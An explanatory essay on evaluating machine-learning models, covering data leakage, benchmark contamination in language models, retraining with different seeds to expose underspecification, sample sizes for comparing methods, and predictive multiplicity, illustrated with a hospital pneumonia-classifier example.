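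Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as a type of leakage, which stretches the term. Their examples include pneumonia models that failed to carry over from one hospital to another, although such a model may have received no information it shouldn't have had. They argue that sampling bias, like the other types, inflates the score through a spurious correlation. However, a test limited to one hospital's patients can still give an accurate score for that hospital, whereas including the same patient in both the training and test data inflates the score even there.

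### 92% accuracy from coin tosses

Feature selection can produce an impressive result even when there is nothing to learn from the data. Suppose a team has 100 patients and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements for each, such as whether a given gene is active, but a coin toss decided every measurement and every diagnosis. The measurements would then contain no information about the diagnoses, so no model could correctly diagnose more than half of new patients on average.

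A typical measurement matches the diagnosis in about 50 of the 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 5. But a few of the 10,000 measurements do much better by luck. The best one will match in about 69 patients, and the best 17 will match in about 66 on average. The team keeps these 17 and only then splits the patients into 50 for training and 50 for testing. Its model takes a majority vote of the 17 measurements.

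The lucky matches are scattered at random over all 100 patients, so each measurement is also right for about 66% of the test patients. The chance that at least nine of the 17 votes are right for a given patient is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}(0.66)^k(0.34)^{17-k}\approx 0.92$$

The team therefore expects a test accuracy of 92%, although the model would do no better than chance on new patients. Most of the fitting happened when the team chose the measurements, and that step used all 100 diagnoses, including those of the test patients. If the team had split the patients first and chosen the best 17 measurements using only the training half, the expected test accuracy would have been 50%.

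Some kinds of leakage affect results on real data much more than others. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared clean and leaky versions of the same analysis on 2,047 tabular datasets. It measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset, a textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Using the test scores to choose among several model configurations raised it by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045.

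Selecting features before the split hardly mattered on typical datasets. It added 0.018 on average in 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases. The coin-toss example has 100 features for every case, which is extreme for an ordinary table but not for genetics, where Ambroise and McLachlan demonstrated this bias in 2002. Roth didn't test images, so the ranking of leaks may differ for X-rays.

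### What a list of known cases can show

For the 2023 journal version of their survey, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that document errors in 17 fields. All 22 found leakage, and together they covered 294 affected studies. The list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024. That seems to be the latest count, since Roth still cites it in May 2026.

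Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these are lower bounds on the number of affected studies, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The counts don't put a bound on the share of studies that leak. Only 20 of the 41 reviews on Princeton University's list are listed with the number of studies examined. Across those 20, 560 of 1,014 studies were affected, or 55%, but that rate shouldn't be applied to machine-learning research in general, because people tend to review fields where they already suspect trouble. The share also ranges from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in a review of satellite imaging, and a single review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 cases.

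The counts also depend on judgement. In their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan reported 329 affected studies, including all 62 in a review of radiology papers on COVID-19. The running list now counts 16 of those 62. The list also doesn't record how far off each result was, and some of the 648 conclusions may well hold after the errors are corrected.

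### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed a line of research on predicting civil wars to see whether its conclusions still held. Political scientists try to predict these wars from facts about a country, such as its income and form of government. For decades they used logistic regression, which gives each variable a single weight. More recently, several papers in leading journals claimed much better results with complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

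Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four contained leaks, and only those four claimed that complex models were better than simple ones. The table gives the best result for each kind of model, before and after correction. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

| Study | Leak | Complex model | Logistic regression |
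|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | Filled gaps in training and test data together | 0.94 → 0.64 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | Reused the filled-in dataset | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.77 → 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | Reused the filled-in dataset | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (2019) | Used stand-ins for the outcome | 99.0% → 97.4% | 98.7% → 97.2% |

Muchlinski and colleagues had a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing. They filled the gaps with imputation, which estimates missing values from those that are present. But they imputed the training and test data together and used the outcome, war or peace, to help estimate the missing values, so the imputed values contained information about the outcome. For the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, for example, the real values for war and peace overlapped heavily,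 while the imputed values fell into two separate clusters. This leak favoured the random forest over logistic regression, because a random forest can link peace to a narrow band of values, while logistic regression's prediction can only rise or only fall as a variable grows.

Imputation mattered here because the procedure was given the outcomes and had to fill in nearly the whole test set. Roth, however, groups imputation with rescaling, among the steps that barely matter.

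Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang in a separate paper, downloaded training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, and then split it. Someone checking only their code would have seen a separate test set. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the two analyses, they reproduced the published AUCs to two decimal places. Experts who wrote two critiques of the original paper, one of them by Wang, also missed the error, and the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in response still contained the leak. Sharing the data helped spread the error to other papers, but it also allowed Kapoor and Narayanan to find it.

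Kaufman and colleagues instead used inputs that depended on the outcome, such as the estimated duration of the war, which exists only if there is a war, and counts of ongoing wars from other datasets. They also compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that predicts the same outcome as last year is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

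The corrections remove the evidence that complex models are better at this task, but they don't prove that simpler models are just as good. The test set of Muchlinski and colleagues contains only 19 outbreaks of war, so an AUC of 0.64 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.14. Kapoor and Narayanan also caution that a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor basis for any comparison. The pattern across all four papers is more persuasive than the result from any one of them.

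### When the test questions are in the training data

Language models can have the same fault on a far larger scale. Developers train them on much of the public internet, where people also post benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and their answers. Test questions can therefore end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Outsiders can check for this directly only when the developer publishes the training data, as with the open model Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. The developers have since fixed this.

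For closed models, one can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. A model should do equally well on both sets if it has learned to solve such problems, but worse on GSM1k if it partly remembers the GSM8K answers.

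This reasoning works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues put most of their effort into ensuring this. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new ones were perhaps slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

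Some models, particularly in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time did almost as well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation. The strongest models may have seen GSM8K too, but remembering the answers wouldn't raise the score of a model that can already solve any problem of this kind.

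Harder tests show larger effects. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Many models scored 10–20% higher on the 2024 edition than expected from their 2025 results. However, one year's contest can be harder than another's. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making new versions of the same questions. A language model turns each question into a template, a generator of suitable values and a program that computes the answer. For example, a question about giving away 2 of 5 apples becomes one about giving away k of n.

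Cheng and colleagues tested 16 leading models from 2025 on versions of the AIME 2024 problems with new values. Average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model did worse. Scores stayed about the same on two control benchmarks, GSM8K, which is famous but easy, and Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely known. Scores on AIME 2025, which had been public for less time, fell half as much as those on AIME 2024. This is good evidence that the models were familiar with particular problems, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and new values can make an individual problem harder.

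In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) contaminated models on purpose to measure the effect on their scores. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, where nothing in the task reveals the right option, then trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on each task. The copy that had not seen the answer was right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answer added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task, and rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain. A test can therefore be contaminated even if its exact wording never appears in the training data. The size of the gain depends on choices such as repeating each answer 32 times in training, so one can't subtract these figures from a real benchmark score.

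The filters developers use to remove test problems from training data mostly detect matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same task as a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these reworded items.

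They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. Scores on a related benchmark didn't improve, though the model was close to guessing on that one anyway. The MuSR result weakens the GSM1k design, because if training on equivalents of old questions also helps with new questions in the same style, a contaminated model can do equally well on both sets. A drop on fresh questions is still evidence of contamination, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Gains from practising on similar problems can fairly count as learning if the claim is that the model can solve MuSR-style puzzles, but not if the claim is that it can reason in general.

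Researchers can sometimes detect contamination by checking whether a model can reproduce test material from memory. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact task text for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task never mentioned, and the model recalled it from the software's history.

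OpenAI stopped reporting this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found far less contamination. But test questions can be flawed even if they were kept out of the training data. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, for example because the tests rejected correct solutions.

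Models that search the web can come across the answers during the test, even if the test questions were removed from their training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that reveal the context of a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

### How to check a split

The hospital's team should first check the pneumonia classifier's data for patient identifiers that appear in both the training and test sets, and then for identical or nearly identical images, because merged collections can hold the same X-ray under two names. If the authors split the data by image, some patients will almost certainly appear in both sets. The NIH collection of chest X-rays has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, and under a random 80/20 split, a patient with four images has a 59% chance of having images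 in both sets. The team can remove overlapping patients from the test set and recompute the accuracy without retraining the model.

*On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) points out that this kind of leak often goes unnoticed because it causes no visible errors. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists warning signs, including unusually high accuracy and training and test curves that move closely together. These signs help detect large leaks, but a leak that adds only four points of accuracy looks like modest progress.

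The split between training and test data also has to match the paper's claim. If the classifier is meant for future patients, the test images should be more recent than the training images. If the claim covers other hospitals, the test set should come from hospitals that contributed no training data, though that doesn't replace a test at the hospital that wants to use the model. The choice of split can change how models rank. When Kapoor and Narayanan split Wang's data by year instead of at random, the best complex model fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression fell only from 0.81 to 0.80.

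For each input, the team should ask whether its value would be known at the moment of prediction. A record of antibiotics is suspicious in a pneumonia model if doctors prescribe them after reading the X-ray. (An input can also be available in use and still be unreliable elsewhere, which makes it a shortcut and needs a different kind of check.)

Finally, the team reruns the whole pipeline from the raw data, fitting every step that learns from data on the training set alone. The gap between the old and new scores shows how much the leak inflated the old one. The team can also shuffle the diagnoses at random before the first step and rerun everything. A clean pipeline should then do no better than chance, whereas the one in the coin-toss example would still report about 92%. Shuffling doesn't expose variables that stand in for the outcome, because it also breaks their link with the diagnosis.

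### What the forms can catch

Kapoor and Narayanan want authors to do much of this work before publication. Their model info sheet has 21 questions, which ask authors to argue that the training and test data never mixed, that every feature is legitimate and that the test set represents the population in the claim. A specific argument is better than a ticked box because a reviewer can challenge it. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have detected the leaks in all four civil-war papers, but they already knew what the leaks were when they tried this. Colaresi and Mahmood could have answered in good faith that they had separated their data, unless a question had led them to trace how someone else had filled in the missing values.

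REFORMS is a broader checklist of 32 items, which 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on in 2023. It also covers errors of interpretation, such as declaring a model fit for clinical use without evidence from outside the test conditions. AI Snake Oil's announcement, *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, acknowledges that a checklist is far from enough. It opens with a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy after testing its model on data identical or similar to the training data. A checklist might have prompted the researchers to recheck how they split their data, but they could still have filled it in wrongly.

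Nobody can verify the answers on either form without the code and data, so both forms depend on computational reproducibility, which a rerun tests. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a wrong answer can give reviewers false assurance, and that subtle leaks may go unnoticed when neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. Some dependencies between cases may be unknown to everyone involved. With a commercial language model, usually only the developer could tell whether the test questions were in the training data, and even a developer who searches for matching text will miss most reworded questions.

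## Retraining the same pipeline to see how much the models differ

Suppose the hospital's team finds no leak, and the pneumonia classifier really is right for 90% of new patients at the hospital that built it. The same pipeline, run with another random seed, might have produced a classifier that is just as accurate there but much better or worse at a second hospital. The team can check for this by retraining the pipeline several times with different seeds and comparing the resulting models on data that differ from the hospital's own.

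### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with similar error on the training distribution. They leave "similar" informal. With an explicit tolerance $\varepsilon$, and $\mathcal{F}$ for all the models the pipeline could return, the near-equal models form the set

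$$\mathcal{F}^*=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ R_P(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(g)+\varepsilon\Big\}$$

A pipeline that selects only for low $R_P$ doesn't distinguish between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so incidental choices such as the seed determine which one it returns. This is harmless if all the members also have similar error $R_Q$ at the second hospital, but otherwise chance determines whether the hospital gets a good or a bad model.

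Some failures have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use them. Every retraining would then produce a model with the same fault, and avoiding it would lower held-out accuracy. In an underspecified pipeline, $\mathcal{F}^*$ may contain a model that works in new settings, which the team could in principle get without losing held-out accuracy.

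### One growth rate, two epidemics

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of epidemics. It divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered, and the number of infected people changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N\approx 1$ and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give a rate of 0.2 a day, so cases double about every three and a half days.

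The two epidemics have very different peaks. Let $s$ and $i$ be the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and let $R_0=\beta D$, the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Since $ds/dt=-\beta s i$, dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{di}{ds}=-1+\frac{1}{R_0\,s}\quad\Rightarrow\quad i=1-s+\frac{\ln s}{R_0}$$

Infections peak when $s=1/R_0$, because each infected person then infects exactly one other. Putting this value into the formula for $i$ gives

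$$i_{\max}=1-\frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}$$

The first pair gives $R_0=3$ and a peak with about 30% of the population infected, while the second gives $R_0=1.4$ and a peak of about 4.5%. In a city of a million people, about 300,000 would be infected at once in the first case and about 45,000 in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so the model was correct. When they fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early cases, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started. More precise counts from the same early weeks would not have helped. Epidemiologists instead constrain $D$ directly with other kinds of data, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

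### The protocol

Nobody can write down $\mathcal{F}^*$ for a neural network, but a team can draw examples from it. D'Amour and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Retrain the pipeline several times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the seed.
2. Check that the models have nearly equal held-out accuracy.
3. Run all of them on a stress test, which checks a stated requirement that held-out accuracy doesn't check, such as working with a new scanner.
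4. Examine the spread of the stress-test scores.

In the last step, the team compares the size of the spread with the spread in held-out accuracy. It also computes the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A strong correlation would mean that the models were not really equal and that held-out accuracy could have identified the better ones. The team then checks whether the differences are systematic or just the noise expected from a small test.

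### What the retrained models did

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If these scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. Held-out accuracy was not clearly correlated with accuracy on the pixelated photos, though a weak correlation would be hard to detect with 50 models.

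The spread depended on how the photos were changed. When they were much too bright, it was only 0.3 points. A larger network trained on far more data did better on every test, but its spread on low-contrast images was still 1.9 points, more than twice that of ResNet-50.

Pixelation lowered the accuracy of all 50 models by roughly 50 points or more, so they shared most of the drop. D'Amour and colleagues argue that changing the seed explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$ and therefore underestimates the problem. That may be true, but this experiment can't show how much of the shared drop a different model from $\mathcal{F}^*$ would have avoided.

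The medical examples are closer to the X-ray case. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights of their final training stage. They performed similarly on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but their AUCs varied more on a fifth type. That test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the smaller size alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models were also calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but clearly differently on the new one.

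The evidence from ten skin-disease classifiers is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types and found variation that was hard to attribute to noise in only one (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests could easily be chance.

Simple models can be underspecified too. Genetic risk scores are weighted sums of genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together, so researchers keep one representative of each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives. The scores performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people outside the British group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so choosing the best score on British data would have been little better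 for the second group than choosing at random.

For language, they pretrained BERT, an early language model, with five random seeds and then fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for various jobs and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On a task of judging how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Accuracy was only weakly related to these correlations, so a model doesn't need strong gender stereotypes to do well. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble each other, so varying only the fine-tuning would not have revealed the whole range.

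Two models with similar overall scores can also respond differently to the same change in the data. D'Amour and colleagues altered hospital records so that measurements from the early morning appeared to come from the afternoon, and removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. After these changes, one model for predicting kidney injury no longer gave 1,400 of its warnings, and another, trained with a different seed, no longer gave 1,206. Only 423 of the lost warnings were common to both models.

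### Separating real differences from test noise

If ten retrained pneumonia classifiers score between 89% and 91% on the same 1,000 images, some may look better than they are. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks with identical settings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. To check whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points.

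Jordan also derives a formula for how much test accuracy varies between retrainings when the true accuracy doesn't. For a two-class problem with error rate $e$ and $n$ test images, the variance is about $e/(2n)$. This assumes that the retrained networks are calibrated as a group, so that of the images which 30% of them label "pneumonia", about 30% do show pneumonia. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 images, the standard deviation is

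$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.7\text{ percentage points}$$

Equally good classifiers could therefore easily score anywhere from 88.6% to 91.4%. Keeping the seed with the highest held-out score would mostly select for luck on those images.

This makes the results on changed data more convincing. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photos and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Underspecification predicts this pattern of nearly equal accuracy on the training distribution and measurable differences away from it. The variation on sketches is still small, though, and much smaller than the spread on pixelated photos.

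Seeds don't always matter under distribution shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found minimal variation between seeds for five types of model on three tabular datasets. Some pipelines are also less stable on the training distribution than Jordan's image classifiers. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large to recognise paraphrases, the true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs.

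### Seeds in speech and language models

Recent systems still have this problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the share of words the system gets wrong. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The model that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

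That reversal is weak evidence of a trade-off. It would happen one time in six by chance if the rankings of the six models on the two tests were unrelated, and a difference of 0.04 points is barely enough to rank them. But the result shows that nobody could have identified the bad model from a test on audiobooks. All six runs started from the same weights, so the spread came mainly from the order of the training data and other randomness during training.

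Ginjala and colleagues mainly studied whether the system works equally well for different groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, results from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. Enlarging a test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made its interval nine times narrower but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged. Training on 960 hours of more varied data helped more. The seed then affected only 6 of 30 fairness measures more than the degree of audio compression did, down from 23.

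Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy failed to improve, they built five more training corpora, and only afterwards retrained one configuration with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

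This is ordinary seed variance rather than underspecification, because the three models did not score equally on the main test. Part of the drop may also come from formatting, since the weakest model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. Other properties hardly changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Retraining the same pipeline can therefore reproduce some behaviours closely while others vary with the seed.

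### Claims that one method beats another

Seed variance also affects the comparison of methods. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference between two methods, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 1.28 if one accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a difference (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the transmission rate). Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated $\sigma$ at 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, so confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Both numbers were more than they could run. For reinforcement learning on language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates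 that a gain of five points needs 16 runs per method, a gain of three points 44, and a gain of two points 99.

Medical-imaging papers often compare a single trained model per method. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of papers on image classification had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as better, counting only the noise from the test set. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variance between seeds. If that variance gives each method a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods has a standard error of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$ points, even with an unlimited test set. A measured lead of one point would then have about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction. With test sets of realistic size, Sanchez and colleagues find that a lead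 of more than three points is necessary to claim that one method is better.

They acknowledge that their figure of one point is probably too high for large tests. It comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation between seeds may be test noise of the kind Jordan describes. For a classifier that errs on 10% of cases, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points on 91 test cases even if all the seeds are equally good. Sanchez and colleagues' model already includes test noise, so adding the variation between seeds counts some of that noise twice. The argument also concerns claims about methods, so a hospital choosing between two finished models can compare them directly, without considering what other seeds would have produced.

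Claims that two methods are equally good need even more care, because a non-significant difference based on two or three runs is very weak evidence of equality. To confirm equality, Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, require the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within a margin chosen in advance. In one of their examples, two methods had AUCs within 0.006 of each other, and the margin was 0.01. With two runs per method, the test would have had only about a 3% chance of confirming equality. Even if the methods were truly identical, raising this to 80% would take twelve runs per method. A larger test set can't replace these runs, because it reduces test noise but not the variation between seeds.

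### Equal accuracy, different patients

Statisticians had studied sets like $\mathcal{F}^*$ long before. In 2001, Leo Breiman named the existence of many models that perform about equally well the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now call a set of such models a Rashomon set. When models in the set give the same person different predictions, the prediction problem has predictive multiplicity. These differences can matter even if the hospital's scanners and patients never change.

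*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures predictive multiplicity in two ways, both relative to a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change.

Their small example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features. There are 25 people with each combination of features, and the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. The best linear classifiers get three of the four combinations right. Four classifiers do this, each wrong on a different combination, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. For every person, one of the four disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

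On the data used to measure accuracy, two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is at most the sum of their error rates. Two pneumonia classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of the images. That limit may not hold at a second hospital, where both error rates are unknown. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets, which chose among many classes, disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photos and on 51% of photos of objects in unusual settings.

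On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave more than 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which such model was chosen. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the competing models with the most conflicts. Retraining with a different random seed would probably change fewer people's predictions.

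Near-equal models can also disagree about a larger share of people in some groups than in others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic people when predicting rearrest, compared with 49% for white and 39% for Black people. The results varied considerably with the performance measure that defined "near-equal". The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also a choice, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that it depends on the application. A reported ambiguity is therefore hard to interpret without the performance measure and tolerance used to calculate it.

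### How many retrainings, and what to do without them

The number of models needed depends on the purpose. A few are enough to tell a spread of 0.1 points from one of 2.4, but estimating the spread precisely or finding a rare bad model takes more. The values in the table's middle column are calculated assuming normally distributed scores.

| Retrainings | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one | Chance of including a model from the worst tenth |
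|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 99% |

Ten runs seems a reasonable minimum for a pipeline that takes little compute to retrain. Three runs were enough to reveal a problem with the Greek models, but three similar scores are weak evidence that there is no problem. If each run has a one-in-three chance of going badly wrong, all three will look fine about 30% of the time.

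Changing only the seed also leaves out other sources of variation. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models can estimate ambiguity quite well if they differ in their training data as well as their parameters. In one comparison, a small set came close to the result from about two million decision trees. The team could retrain the X-ray classifier on slightly different samples of patients as well as with different seeds.

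Retraining a large model even once may be too expensive. Retesting the same saved model is much cheaper, but it measures only the variation from random choices during testing. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared the two for a model that finds objects in images. Retesting a saved model with new random choices changed its score by no more than 5% relative to the average, while retraining changed it by 12–43%.

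Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute, and D'Amour and colleagues did this with the eye-disease models. In practice, this gives a lower bound on how much the models differ, since their BERT results show that the seed in the first stage can matter too. For some standard models, other researchers have already done the training that takes the most compute. Knopov and Shvai used a collection of a thousand small image classifiers and MultiBERTs, a public collection that includes 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds.

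Using the spread from another pipeline, or from a smaller version of the same one, is riskier. Ginjala and colleagues found that the spread in their main fairness measure grew by 37% when they went from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings, so a small trial run would have underestimated it. If the team can't retrain the model, it can still stress-test the finished one, but the result applies only to that model. If the developer later retrains it for an update, the new version needs its own test, even if the code and data are the same.

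### Averaging the models

A team can install all of the retrained models and average their outputs instead of picking one. This combination is called an ensemble, and it reduces the role of luck. In one lymph-node test from the studies that Sanchez and colleagues collected, averaging cut the standard deviation of AUC between runs from 0.024 to 0.005. Averaging often improves accuracy too. In one of Jordan's experiments, individual networks were about 87.5% accurate and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%.

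Averaging can't remove a fault that most of the models share, though. If eight of ten pneumonia classifiers rely on a feature that is misleading at the second hospital, the average of all ten probably will too, and more consistently. D'Amour and colleagues found that the average of all 50 ResNets did not beat the best single one on pixelated photos. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of averaging, because finding the best model requires labelled pixelated photos. A team without them would have to pick a model at random, and averaging is usually safer.

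An ensemble also hides disagreement if it reports only the average. Five classifiers that all give an X-ray a score of 0.6 produce the same average as three that give 1 and two that give 0, but in the second case the answer depends on which model the hospital installed. The team should keep the individual outputs. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes methods for adjusting models that perform almost equally well so that their predictions agree more closely. Closer agreement makes decisions less arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that they are correct.

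D'Amour and colleagues prefer to add the missing requirement to the pipeline, for example by selecting models that pass a stress test. The team would then need separate data to test the selected model. The stress test also has to resemble the change the hospital expects, because among the 50 ResNets, the models that did well on one kind of corrupted photo were not reliably better on another.

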